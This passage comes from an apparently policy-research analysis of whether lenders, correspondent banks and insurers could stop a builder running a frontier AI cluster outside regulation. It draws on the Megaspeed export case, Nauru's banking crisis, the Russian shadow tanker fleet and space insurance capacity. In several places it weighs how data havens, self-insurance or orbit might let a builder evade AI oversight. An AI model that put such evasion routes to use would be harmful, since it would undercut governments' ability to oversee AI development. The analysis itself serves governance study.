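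The lenders mostly delayed loans, though. One bank and one fund reportedly turned down particular loans, while the others asked questions. If Zankore gets its licence in January, its lenders may release the money after a delay of a few months. Singaporean bankers expect loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, Faisal reports. At the rate estimated for American data centers, a delay that long would cost the reference cluster's builder $2.75 billion to $5.5 billion. Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told Tan that the controls would slow the boom more than derail it for well-placed banks.

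Two other events could each have made banks nervous about Asian neoclouds. News of the Nvidia scandal broke shortly before the rule, and Washington blacklisted Megaspeed five days after the rule took effect. Some lenders may also have slowed their lending earlier because they expected the rule, which The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported in advance.

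Perhaps the biggest limitation of this evidence is that Zankore and the other borrowers want to stay within the law, and neoclouds across the region are hurrying to apply for licences. Nobody has yet seen how these lenders treat a builder that openly refuses to apply, although it is hard to imagine them being more generous. The stalled loans also don't show whether banks would refuse a builder that rejects AI inspections but breaks no export rule, because these lenders were responding to a law with large penalties and no such law exists for AI training.

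### Megaspeed and the years before the checks

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is an example of how much can happen before lenders start asking questions. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it breached export controls, including by smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US government blacklisted it and six related companies only on 24 November 2026, according to *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026).

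According to a headline in The Information, Nvidia chip sales to China linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, total more than $7 billion. If that is right, the chips cost a fifth as much as the reference cluster's hardware, and the same money would buy roughly 200 megawatts of that hardware at the same prices.

Bridge, which borrowed from mainstream lenders, sold Megaspeed computing capacity at a data center in Malaysia. It replaced Megaspeed with another customer only in early 2026, according to a memo it sent its lenders that February. General Prohibition 10 applied even before Megaspeed was blacklisted, but whether a lender breached it depended on what the lender knew, and a search of the restricted lists would not yet have turned up Megaspeed's name.

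The Singaporean authorities could not have supplied the missing facts. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government doesn't enforce American export controls and lacks full information about where the chips end up. It had asked Washington for details of the Megaspeed case and received only some. Under the November rule, Megaspeed would need a licence for each new shipment to Singapore or Malaysia, so a lender could find the problem by demanding to see the licence, even without knowing the chips' final destination.

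## Why banks leave small island states, and what that means for hosting a cluster

Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers, or a whole country, because checking them costs more than the bank earns from them, even if they have broken no law. This practice, called de-risking, has hit small island states especially hard. Such states are also natural candidates for a data haven, a small country that lets a builder run a cluster beyond the reach of other governments' AI rules. A builder there would depend on a banking system that could lose its foreign links for reasons unrelated to AI.

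### Why a small country is an unprofitable customer

A correspondent bank has to check each foreign bank it serves, however little business that bank brings. Suppose an island's bank sends $100 million a year through its correspondent, which earns a fee of 0.2%, or $200,000. The checks cost $300,000 a year, and there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $200 million fine. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

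$200,000 − $300,000 − (0.001 × $200 million) = −$300,000

The correspondent bank loses $300,000 a year on average. It would still lose $100,000 if the risk of a fine disappeared, because its fees don't cover the cost of the checks. It would break even only if the island's payments grew to $250 million a year.

The World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024) names the same two causes in the Pacific: too little business and stricter enforcement of AML rules. It concludes that better compliance is necessary but will not be enough to keep the banks. Crime seems to be a minor factor. Australia's AML regulator rated the risk from money that migrants send home to the Pacific as low. But none of the six Pacific states assessed between 2018 and 2023 scored above moderate on supervising their banks.

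### How many links have gone

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, produces the standard counts from data on Swift payment messages. The figures below are from its *CPMI correspondent banking chartpack* (2023) and cover 2011 to 2022.

| Sub-region | Change in correspondents, all currencies | Change in correspondents, dollar payments | Correspondents left in 2022 |
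|---|---|---|---|
| Melanesia (includes Fiji and Vanuatu) | −62.6% | −76.0% | 564 |
| Polynesia (includes Samoa and Tonga) | −54.0% | −65.5% | 292 |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | −50.7% | 1,596 |
| Micronesia (includes Nauru and Kiribati) | −43.9% | −56.5% | 23 |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% | 8,709 |

The three Pacific sub-regions together had 879 correspondent banks left, about 60% fewer than in 2011. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) reports the same 60% decline and says it is double the world average. The totals overstate the number of separate banks because BIS counts a correspondent once for each pair of countries in which it is active.

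No newer count seems to be public. In *Cross-border payments*, Smets (2025) described the banks' retreat to an audience of central bank governors using figures that still ended in 2022. The decline has probably continued, since an Asian Development Bank director called it a growing problem in May 2026 (PINA, *ADB, partners move to safeguard Pacific access to global banking*, 2026).

The value of a country's cross-border payments can rise even as it loses correspondent banks. Fiji lost 66% of its correspondents, but the value of its cross-border payments rose by 61%. The remaining banks handle more money and can charge more for it. According to the WorldBank, migrants sending money from Australia and New Zealand to Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu in early 2024 paid 8.7% to 11.2% of the amount sent, while the global average was 6.4%.

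### Nauru's search for a bank

Nauru, a Pacific island that uses the Australian dollar, had only one bank, an agency of Australia's Bendigo Bank. In a joint statement with Nauru's government in November 2023, Bendigo Bank (2023) said it intended to leave by December 2024 to simplify its business. Nauru was its only operation abroad. The bank did not mention money laundering, so this was de-risking only in the loose sense that it left a small market it did not consider worth serving.

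In 2024, after Nauru had switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing, the state-owned Bank of China signed a memorandum with Nauru to explore solutions to the country's banking problem. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warned that the Bank of China might promote the yuan over the Australian dollar, and that foreign banks could cut their links with Nauru if the new bank did not follow global rules.

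Australia wanted one of its own banks to take over. Bendigo agreed to stay until June 2025, which gave the Australian government time to find one. On 9 December 2024 Australia and Nauru signed a treaty in which Australia promised Nauruans continued access to banking and gave their government financial support. Australia's foreign ministry announced that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia would open on the island (DFAT, *Nauru-Australia Treaty*, 2024). The Australian Treasury (2024) called the bank's decision an important outcome of the government's talks with Australian banks.

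Nauru's search for a replacement bank took 13 months, even with two governments competing to help. Everyone on the island then had to change banks. APIBC's *CBA to replace Bendigo Bank in Nauru* (2025) describes the government urging residents and businesses to open new accounts early so that salaries, benefits and royalties would not stop. PINA reported that the Commonwealth Bank opened within days of Bendigo's closure, so Nauru was never without a bank for long.

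### Belize and Jamaica

Between 2011 and 2022, Belize lost 54% of its correspondent banks and Jamaica lost 47%. In the same period, the value of cross-border payments over Swift fell by 30% in Belize but rose by 57% in Jamaica.

The BIS figures don't explain the difference. Belize may have had less business to begin with, or its payments may have moved to channels that Swift does not record. But Jamaica and Fiji show that a country can lose about half or more of its correspondent banks and still send and receive more money than before. Keeping one reliable correspondent therefore matters more to a data haven than how many it loses.

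### Has the rescue worked?

The largest rescue scheme is the World Bank project, which the Bank's board approved in August 2024 with $68 million for seven countries. Solomon Islands has since joined, taking the total to $77 million. The project's main tool is a standby bank or other financial firm that would provide correspondent services if a member country lost, or was about to lose, its last correspondent in an important currency. Finding a new correspondent normally takes six to nine months, and the standby firm is supposed to cover that period.

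The project took effect in April 2025 and missed its targets for that year, according to the *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pacific Islands Forum, the regional organisation that runs the project. By December the project had spent 0.6% of its money, mostly on setting up an office. Four firms had offered to be the standby provider, and the Forum planned to sign a contract by June 2026.

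*Pacific advances efforts to strengthen banking links* (Ganivatu, 2026) reports that the steering committee discussed a feasibility study and other next steps in June, but it names no provider. According to PINA's *Forum expands effort to tackle Correspondent Banking challenges across Pacific* (2026), the Forum's secretary general said the office was now well established and could "hopefully" start on individual countries' problems. The fallback is therefore still untested in a real emergency.

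The United States has mostly helped by coordinating. Development Asia's *Update on the CBR Roadmap & Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationship Project* records that the US Treasury signed a memorandum with the Forum's secretariat. The United States and Australia also held a banking forum for the region in July 2024. Nauru, which is not a member of the World Bank project, is the clearest success. It kept its banking services because a government with a strategic interest found a bank willing to operate there.

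### What the cluster would pay through its host

The reference cluster would cost $50 billion, far more than any of these economies produces in a year. Fiji has about 930,000 people and produces very roughly $6 billion a year, so the cluster would cost about eight times its yearly output. Tuvalu has 11,300 people and produces around $60 million a year, so the cluster would cost about 800 times its yearly output. Even if Fiji's bank deposits equalled a full year of output, they would cover only about an eighth of the price. The money would have to come from abroad, and most of it would never need to enter the host country.

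| Payment | Size | Does it have to pass through the host's banks? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $35 billion | no |
| Land, buildings, power equipment and cooling | $15 billion | only the part that goes to local landowners, firms and workers |
| Electricity | about $1.3 billion a year | only if a local utility supplies it |
| Local wages | $25 million a year for 500 people at $50,000 each (assumed) | usually |
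| Local taxes and fees | whatever the government negotiates | usually |
| Customers' payments for computing power | depends on the business | no |

The builder's company, which may be registered in a third country, can pay a chip supplier, collect customers' fees and repay its lenders through transfers between foreign bank accounts. A foreign construction firm can also accept payment abroad, although it needs some local money for wages and supplies.

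Electricity could be the largest local bill, but on a small island the builder would probably have to bring its own power station and could pay a foreign company for the fuel. Wages, taxes and local services would then be the main payments that needed a bank on the island. The assumed wage bill is only 0.05% of the cluster's price but about 40% of Tuvalu's yearly output.

### Could losing the link stop the cluster?

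One view is that a microstate cannot host a frontier cluster because its access to foreign money depends on one or two foreign banks. If they left, the builder could not easily pay local staff or taxes, and the host's imports would suffer. Replacing a bank usually takes six to nine months. If construction stopped for that long, the builder would lose $2.75 billion to $4.1 billion at the rate estimated for American data centers.

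But construction would probably continue. The builder could keep paying its main suppliers abroad, and a company spending $50 billion can go to a lot of trouble to get $25 million a year to its workers. The cluster depends most on the payments for chips, which don't have to go through a bank on the island.

The cluster might make the island more profitable for its correspondent bank. If $1.3 billion a year of electricity payments went through the correspondent in the earlier example, a 0.2% fee would bring it $2.6 million, far more than the checks cost. As long as the cluster broke no sanctions or export rules, the bank would have a good reason to stay. If a government sanctioned the builder, the bank would probably leave quickly, because a penalty like BNP Paribas's would far exceed the fee.

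The weak banking link therefore does little to block the builder's money, but it is much more dangerous for the host's population, who have nowhere else to bank. Money sent home by migrants equals 43% of output in Tonga and 30% in Samoa, according to the World Bank, and a correspondent bank that left because of the cluster would interrupt those payments too. The standby provider might not help, because it must check the banks it serves and would have the same concerns about the cluster.

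### Pressure from the bank's home government

A government that wanted to stop the cluster could exploit this weakness in the host. Nauruans' deposits at Bendigo were in Australia, under an Australian regulator, and the Commonwealth Bank is also Australian. If Australia objected to a cluster on Nauru, it could order the Commonwealth Bank to stop serving the builder, or warn Nauru's government that the bank might leave. It might not need to make the threat openly, because Nauru has just learned, over more than a year, how hard it is to replace a bank.

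Australia has so far used banking as an inducement. The Lowy Institute notes that the treaty containing its offer also covers security and telecommunications. In DFAT's *Opening of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s presence in Nauru*, an Australian minister said the work was "not just about banking" but about a safer and more stable region.

Actually withdrawing the bank would be hard to justify. It would punish a population the size of a small town's for one builder's project, and it would undo what Australia, the United States and the World Bank have been trying to achieve in the Pacific. It could also give the Bank of China another chance. With a Chinese bank, the host would face pressure from Beijing instead of Canberra, and Washington could still threaten the Bank of China with sanctions, despite its size.

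A host would be harder to pressure if it had several banks from different countries, or if its government earned enough from the cluster to be willing to accept years of poor banking. In most microstates, though, the government would probably get a quiet warning before any bank had to leave, and could respond by refusing the builder a permit.

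## Insurance as a condition of lending and trade, tested on the Russian tanker fleet

Lenders such as CoreWeave's won't release money without proof of insurance, because one accident could destroy much of their collateral. Suppose the reference cluster's owners put in $4.2 billion and borrow the rest, and a fire destroys a tenth of the site, worth $5 billion. The loss is more than the owners' whole stake, and an SPV has no other assets to pay for new chips. Without insurance, the lenders would bear the rest of the loss, and the tenant would probably stop paying rent for the damaged halls.

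### What a data center insures, and how much insurers can take on

During construction, the cluster's owner buys cover for damage and delays, and cargo insurance for equipment in transit. Once the cluster is running, property insurance pays for damage and business interruption insurance replaces lost income. Other policies cover injured workers, harm to third parties, professional mistakes, pollution and cyberattacks.

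Insuring data centers involves very large sums by the industry's standards. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of some sites at $10 billion to $30 billion for construction alone. The largest bridges and tunnels need $5 billion to $10 billion of cover. Data centers could bring insurers about $10 billion in new premiums in 2026, twice what the whole aviation market pays in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Offer a Potential $10 Billion Windfall for Insurers* (2026).

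Insurance capacity, the most that insurers together will cover on one risk, is already short for sites of this size. Some large insurers now accept a few billion dollars of risk at one data center. If each covered $2 billion, it would take 25 of them to fully insure the reference cluster. S&P Global Ratings doubts that the industry can fully insure even sites worth $20 billion to $30 billion.

Lenders to lawful projects therefore already accept gaps in insurance cover. Owners will probably keep much of the risk of lost income and damaged computing hardware, often through a captive, which is an insurance company that a business sets up to cover its own losses. A captive's ability to pay claims depends on its owner's finances. Google could rebuild a burnt data hall from its own cash, but a project company with a single site could not.

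### Why reinsurance leads back to a few regulated centres

Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. An insurer that covers $2 billion of a cluster might keep $200 million of the risk and pay reinsurers to take the other $1.8 billion. Only a company with large reserves and risks spread around the world can safely promise such sums for one site. Much of the business therefore goes to a few big firms in places such as London, Munich, Zurich and Bermuda, all four of which apply Western sanctions.

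This gives Western governments some hold over insurers they don't supervise. An insurer in a lenient country could sign a policy for the whole reference cluster. But without reinsurance, one bad fire would bankrupt the insurer and leave the lenders unpaid, so a careful lender would ask who the reinsurers were.

A state can also act as the reinsurer. China has a large state-owned reinsurer, and Russia's central bank owns one that became important after 2022, when Western governments began using marine insurance against Russia's oil trade.

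### How the 2022 price cap used insurers

A shipowner needs protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance, which pays for harm to others, such as an oil spill, a wreck that blocks a channel or injuries to crew. Most owners get it from mutual clubs, in which shipowners insure one another. The 12 clubs of the International Group insure roughly 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, share large claims and buy reinsurance together. Ports generally require proof of insurance before admitting a tanker, so a government with authority over the clubs can affect ships that never visit its ports.

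After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the G7 countries, the EU and partners such as Australia (together, the G7+) used this power to cap the price of Russian oil rather than to stop its export. Russia supplied 11–13% of the world's oil, and they feared that a complete ban on shipping services would cause shortages, according to *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, a study from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (Kaca and Pastucha, 2026). From 5 December 2022, G7+ insurers, shipowners and brokers could serve a cargo of Russian crude only if it had sold for $60 a barrel or less. Caps on refined products followed in February 2023.

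An insurer rarely sees the contract for the oil, so the rules let it rely on a signed statement that the price was under the cap, as long as it had no reason to doubt the statement. This kept the work manageable for the clubs, but a false statement could keep a ship insured.

In the first months of 2023, Russia sold its oil well below the cap. But *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the cap worked only while Russia needed Western ships and insurance. Russia was already assembling a fleet to do without them. The EU and Britain later lowered their cap on crude in two steps to $44.10. The United States and Japan did not join the first cut.

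### The shadow fleet in figures

The shadow fleet consists of tankers that carry sanctioned oil with hidden ownership and without mainstream Western services. Its size depends on the definition. Kaca and Pastucha cite a count of 1,480 active tankers worldwide in December 2025, including ships that serve Iran and Venezuela, up from about 600 before 2022. In October 2025, S&P Global reported a lower estimate of 1,150 from the shipbroker BRS. At least 700 tankers work for Russia, though far fewer carry its oil in any one month. The KSE Institute, a research group in Kyiv, counted 184 shadow tankers carrying Russian oil in October 2026, alongside 101 ordinary tankers (*Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker*, 2026).

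The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) publishes monthly figures on who carries Russian oil. The table uses the October 2025 figures from Katinas and Raghunandan, and those in *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Raghunandan and Katinas, 2025) and *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026).

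| Month | Oil counted | Shadow tankers under sanctions | Other shadow tankers | Tankers with G7+ owners or insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | crude | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| November 2025 | crude | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| October 2026 | crude and products | 60% | about 3% | 37% |

Much of the jump in the first column between October and November 2025 probably came from governments adding ships already carrying Russian oil to their sanctions lists, because the share of unlisted shadow tankers fell by 11 points at the same time. The shadow fleet's total share rose less, from 62% to 72%. The 2026 row is not strictly comparable, since mainstream tankers carry many of the refined products. But more than a third of Russia's seaborne oil still travelled on ships with G7+ owners or insurers almost four years after the price cap began.

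Doing without mainstream services is expensive. Moscow paid around $14 billion for more than 400 tankers, often at two or three times their scrap value. In 2024 the embargo and the price cap together added about $13.70 a barrel to the cost of transporting Urals, Russia's main export grade, which is nearly a quarter of the $60 cap. Only part of that increase comes from the loss of good insurance, because a voyage from the Baltic to India is also three or four times as long as one to a European port.

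Russia also has to sell its oil at a discount. Before the war, Russia's Urals crude cost $1 to $3 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. *Holding its ground* (Voloshin, 2026) puts the gap at around $25 in September 2026. The discount has been volatile, though, and shrank to its lowest level in years in March 2026, when the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz left buyers short of oil.

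But Russia's crude exports in the fourth year of the war were still 6% above their pre-invasion volume, according to a CREA report covered in Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026), although revenue was lower. Kaca and Pastucha, however, find that oil exports fell by around 10% between 2022 and 2024, and that the Russian state's oil and gas income fell by a third between 2021 and 2025 after inflation. Russia has since recovered some of that lost income because of high oil prices. It earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude in October 2026, the most in Wickenden's data, which begin in January 2022.

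### Who insures the shadow fleet

Russian insurers have taken over much of the business of insuring shadow tankers. KSE Institute identified Russian insurance for 78 of the 184 shadow tankers active in October 2026, or 42%. The August figure was 52 of 166, or 31%, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers Amid Ukraine W* (2026).

Baltic coastal states spent a year collecting insurance certificates from passing ships. They found Russian or Russia-affiliated cover on more than a third of oil tankers, Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* reports. Russia's central bank backs some of this cover, so there may well be money to pay a claim. But if one of these tankers spilled oil on a Danish beach, sanctions would prevent the insurer from paying Denmark. India recognises some of these insurers, so their certificates are still useful for trade.

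Small insurers outside Russia have also covered some of these ships. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Maritime Mutual, a family-run insurer in New Zealand, had covered tankers carrying tens of billions of dollars' worth of Iranian and Russian oil. New Zealand police had searched its offices, and the company denied breaching sanctions. New Zealand has its own sanctions on Russia, so the case suggests that even in a country that applies sanctions, an insurer can serve this trade for years before the authorities act. Small insurers may find the risk worthwhile because they have less mainstream business to lose than the large clubs, much as mid-sized Chinese banks find it worthwhile to handle Iran's oil payments.

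Other ships sail on forged papers. When Belgium detained the tanker Ethera in March 2026, inspectors found 45 violations, including false certificates and a false Guinean flag. A ship that claims a flag without permission is legally stateless, and CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) notes that it is also uninsured. Organised suppliers can provide such papers. Paulson's *EU Sanctions* (2026), a notice from the P&I club West, reports that in July 2026 the EU sanctioned a man it considers the central figure behind a network of fraudulent ship registries, with links to Dominica, Samoa, Laos and other countries.

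The cost of poor insurance falls largely on countries with no part in the trade. In March 2026 the Arctic Metagaz, a Russian-flagged ship carrying 60,000 tonnes of gas, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month. Russia sent no salvage operation, so Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the ship. Kaca and Pastucha expect that a large oil spill would cost coastal states hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up.

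### What enforcement has added in 2026

The EU's main tool is a list of vessels that may not enter its ports or buy European services, including insurance. The list reached 632 ships with the 20th sanctions package in April and more than 670 with the 21st in July. The July package also lets member states confiscate and sell the cargo of shadow tankers they detain, and it covers ships that refuel the fleet.

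The EU has also begun to sanction the replacement insurers. It listed the Russian company Soglasie in April, and on 16 November it added Moscow-based Balance Insurance, which it says covered a sanctioned tanker (Schuler, 2026, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*). A week later the European Commission proposed a ban on all tankers insured in Russia and sanctions on more than 70 more vessels (Xinhua, 2026, *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia*). All 27 member states must agree, and the Commission has not defined "insured in Russia". An S&P analyst cited by FleetLeaks expects little immediate effect. A check of tankers unloading in the Netherlands in November found none with Russian insurance, so the ban might exclude ships that already stay away.

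The April package created the legal basis for a much stronger measure, a full ban on maritime services for Russian oil at any price, but the EU will activate it only after coordinating with the G7. Paulson noted in April that the EU had not set a date, and it still had not by July. Greece and Malta have resisted the ban, partly because they expect the business to move to shipowners elsewhere, and RUSI considers full G7 agreement unrealistic under the current US administration. In March 2026 the US issued temporary licences for sales of Russian oil already at sea.

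A full ban might hurt Russia. In January 2026, tankers with G7-linked owners, operators, flags or insurers still loaded 23% of Russia's crude exports, according to Lin (2026). Mary Melton of the shipbroker Braemar estimated that Russia's existing dark fleet could carry only 80% of the exports from western Russia. She told Lloyd's List that Russia would need 39 more tankers to maintain its exports (*EU sanctions plan will complete Russia's shift into the shadow fleet*). Old tankers of the right sizes have sold for $30 million to $40 million each, so 39 would cost about $1.4 billion. That is less than a week of Russia's October revenue from seaborne crude. Finding the ships would take longer, and one Greek shipowner who still carries Russian oil expected smaller shipments at first.

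Boarding ships has changed the fleet's behaviour more visibly. Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden have each detained at least one shadow tanker. In mid-June the British navy seized the Smyrtos in the English Channel on suspicion that its Cameroonian flag was false. In the following months the maritime data company Windward saw no falsely flagged tanker load Russian oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). The number of falsely flagged shadow vessels of all kinds fell from 112 to 40 in the year to October 2026.

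Many of the ships moved to the Russian flag. A navy can board a stateless ship with little legal difficulty, but boarding a Russian-flagged one risks a confrontation with Russia. RUSI doubted that Russia would register most of the fleet, because a flag state is answerable for its ships' accidents. New registrations slowed from 25 in December 2025 to three in June 2026, but Russian-flagged tankers still delivered 47% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil in October 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

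### How far a cluster resembles a tanker

The price cap is an imperfect test of what refusing insurance can do, because the governments behind it wanted Russian oil to reach the market. A government trying to stop a cluster would forbid insurers to cover it at all. Iran is a closer parallel, because the United States has tried to stop its oil exports completely. Yet shadow tankers carried 1.67 million barrels a day from Iran to China in 2025, more than on any other route that Kaca and Pastucha examined.

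A cluster differs from a tanker in several ways that affect how much insurance matters:

| | Shadow tanker | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about $35 million | $50 billion |
| Income | $5–8 million for a voyage from the Baltic to India in early 2025 | rent or fees, or nothing if the builder only wants a model |
| Location | moves, and can change its flag | fixed |
| Who can demand proof of insurance | ports and lenders | the host government and lenders |
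| Who pays for an uninsured accident | often coastal states | mostly the owner and lenders |

Tankers are much easier to run without good insurance than the reference cluster would be, because they cost less and quickly earn back their price. At $8 million a voyage, an owner earns back the price of a $35 million ship in five trips, before fuel and crew. A fleet also spreads the risk, because the loss of one ship leaves the rest working. The reference cluster costs about as much as 1,400 such tankers and stands in one place. If the chance of losing it completely were one in 500 each year (an invented figure), the average loss would be only $100 million a year, but the owner would have to survive a single loss of $50 billion, which a rich state could do but most companies could not.

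A cluster at a fixed site is easier to find than a ship, but its owner needs insurance less often. A tanker's operator may have to show an insurance certificate at every port, whereas a cluster stays in its host country, where a government that wants it can waive the insurance rules. The hardware has to be shipped there, but the owner could do this without insurance. Losing one delivery among many would be serious but bearable, provided the supplier could still sell the owner replacements.

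The tanker precedent is also most misleading about how easy it is to find replacements. Russia could replace Western shipping because old tankers were for sale. More than 40% of the 343 tankers that joined its shadow fleet between February 2022 and March 2025 came from sellers in the EU, which was sanctioning Russia at the time. A cluster needs about half a million recent chips, and if they are American-designed, Washington can refuse to license the sale. The shadow fleet is therefore little evidence that a builder could get around chip controls as easily as it could replace an insurer.

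If a builder depends on lenders, a refusal of insurance could well stop the project. The lenders could waive the insurance requirement, but few would leave $50 billion of collateral uninsured in a country where they might not be able to seize it. A rich host government could persuade some of them by promising to cover losses, if they trusted it to pay.

Premise 4, however, concerns builders who already have the money, and the tanker fleet is evidence against the insurance half of that premise. Russia lost access to most of the world's best marine insurance whenever it sold above the cap, so it turned to its own insurers, weak certificates and ships that coastal states may have to rescue. Insurers' refusals raised Russia's costs and moved the risk of accidents onto others, but they did not stop a trade that the state was determined to continue. A state building a cluster could likewise cover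 its own losses. A private builder with enough cash could go without insurance. A fire might ruin it, but an insurer's refusal would not stop it from switching the cluster on.

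## How much orbital hardware the space insurance market can cover

An orbital data center is a group of satellites that carry AI chips, run them on solar power and send the results to Earth. Orbit may appeal to someone building a cluster outside regulation because no inspector could walk into it. The builder would still need a launching state willing to leave the cluster alone, because satellites need a rocket to reach orbit and, under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps legal authority over it. A failed launch can also destroy the hardware in minutes, and insurers can cover much less of it than they could on the ground.

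### What space insurers cover

Chaney and Hirano, of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, describe the main types of cover:

| Cover | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch | manufacture, transport and assembly | damage to the satellite or rocket |
| Launch | from ignition until the satellite separates from the rocket | loss, damage or failure of the satellite |
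| Launch plus one | the launch and the first year in orbit | the same, over the riskiest period |
| In-orbit | after separation, usually renewed every year | complete or partial failure of the satellite |
| Third-party liability | any stage | injury to other people or damage to their property |

Launch plus one is the most common policy. A specialist broker asks up to 40 insurers for bids and splits the policy among many of them.

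Insurers collect roughly $500 million a year in premiums from all their space customers, according to Claims Journal's *Space Startups Seek Insurance for Orbital AI Data Centers*, a Reuters report from June 2026. Capacity is the most they can cover on one launch or satellite. If insurers covered ten launches for $300 million each at a rate of 5%, they would promise to pay up to $3 billion and collect $150 million in premiums, half the payout for one failed launch.

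Chaney and Hirano found in 2019 that, in every year since 2016, space insurers' total premiums for the year would have been too small to cover a claim on the largest policy.

### The losses of 2023 and the recovery

Two large communications satellites, ViaSat-3 and Inmarsat-6 F2, failed after launch in 2023. Scott and Sahraee, of the law firm Reed Smith, put the potential claims at about $350 million and $420 million, in a year when insurers expected to collect $550 million in premiums. Insurance Insider's *SpainSat loss jolts space insurance market after brief return to profit* (2026) puts losses for 2023 and 2024 together at nearly $2 billion, almost double the premiums.

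Brit, Hiscox and Volante left the market, Canopius stopped taking new business, and Munich Re cut back. The remaining insurers raised their rates by 50% to 150%. Gallagher's *Space market update Q4 2025* (2026) reports that total claims for the two years later fell from $1.9 billion to $1.5 billion, because some damaged satellites were in better condition than expected and insurers negotiated settlements.

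Higher rates brought insurers back. The former Hiscox and Volante teams returned as Phemis and Aesir Space. By the last weeks of 2025, insurers were heading for a profit of about $500 million.

On 26 December, insurers learned that SpainSat NG-2, a Spanish military communications satellite, might be a total loss. The loss was confirmed, and the claim was €352 million, or $405 million. Gallagher's *Space insurance market update Q1 2026* (2026) estimates that this loss raised the 2025 loss ratio, meaning claims as a share of premiums, from about 15% to about 75%. Subtracting the claim from insurers' expected profit leaves about $95 million.

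Sources disagree about how the loss affected prices. Insurance Insider reported in March 2026 that the loss had pushed rates back up, while Gallagher found in April that the effect was muted and that many buyers could still get reductions. Gallagher is a broker and has a reason to tell clients that prices are falling. But in July, Gallagher's *Space Insurance Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) still described growing competition, even though the insurer HDI Global had left the market in May. New insurers had added more than $70 million of capacity. The only significant claim since SpainSat was about $30 million for BlueBird 7, a satellite lost in a failed Blue Origin launch in April.

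Gallagher's April figures also allow a rough estimate of total capacity. It had grown by about $100 million, or a little over 15%, which implies a total of at most $770 million per risk. *SpaceX's million-satellite license* (Sellers, 2026) puts it at well under $1 billion. Insurers very rarely commit all of that to one risk, so Gallagher also estimates the "competitive capacity", the amount they readily compete to provide. This is around $300 million, and significantly less for new technology. By July, some insurers that were short of premiums had become more willing to cover new technology, but Gallagher gave no new figure.

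### Insuring $35 billion of hardware

Suppose the builder of the reference cluster put all its computing hardware into orbit and asked for a single policy. Insurers would readily cover less than 1% of it:

$300 million / $35 billion ≈ 0.9%

Even at its theoretical maximum capacity, the space insurance market could cover only about 2% of the orbital hardware's value. At an assumed premium rate of 5%, insuring the full $35 billion would cost $1.75 billion, or three and a half times the premiums insurers collect from all their space customers in a year.

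The 5% rate may be too low. Chaney and Hirano report that launch-plus-one cover for proven technology cost 20% of the insured sum in 2003 and 2–3% in 2019. Later increases of 50% to 150% would bring the 2019 rates to between 3% and 7.5%. But Insurance Insider reports that by late 2025 rates had reached levels not seen since the early 2000s, which suggests a higher figure. At 15%, the premium would be $5.25 billion. The $35 billion also excludes the solar panels, cooling equipment and launches, which the builder would want to insure too.

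The space insurance market, with $500 million in yearly premiums, is small partly because few satellite owners want to buy. Gallagher finds that owners of large constellations (fleets of satellites that work together) have little interest in insurance, and that few of the newer companies' satellites have any cover beyond launch. Some insurers already accept a few billion dollars of risk at a single data center on the ground, so the industry could afford to cover more in orbit if it came to trust the technology.

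High rates attracted new space insurers after 2024, and steady demand from orbital data centers could attract more. But insurers would have to commit more than a hundred times what they now readily offer on one risk. One $405 million claim used up most of the industry's expected profit for a year.

### Buying cover launch by launch

A builder would spread $35 billion of hardware over many rockets and could insure each launch separately, so comparing the whole cluster's value with the insurance capacity for one risk overstates the shortage. With $300 million of hardware on each rocket, the builder would need 117 launches. If insurers would cover only $100 million per launch because the technology was new, it would need 350. According to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket.

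Separate launches also spread the risk. Suppose each of the 117 launches independently has a 3% chance of failure. Insurers could expect to pay for three or four failures, or about $1.05 billion, and the chance of more than eight failures would be about 1%. At a 5% rate they would collect $1.75 billion in premiums. Insurers could plausibly find the capital for this, though it would be several times larger than any space business they now insure.

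The 3% is invented and would be optimistic for a new rocket. Chaney and Hirano found that new rockets fail a quarter of the time on each of their first two launches, counting test launches. Starship had reached orbit only twice by 1 December 2026.

A more serious problem is that the losses might not be independent. The satellites would probably share a design, and Chaney and Hirano warn that a faulty component could disable many satellites in a constellation, even though mass production may make each one more reliable. If a cooling flaw ruined a fifth of the reference cluster's hardware, the loss would be $7 billion, which is what the whole space insurance market collects in premiums over 14 years. The flaw might also take months to appear, and most of the satellites could be in orbit by then.

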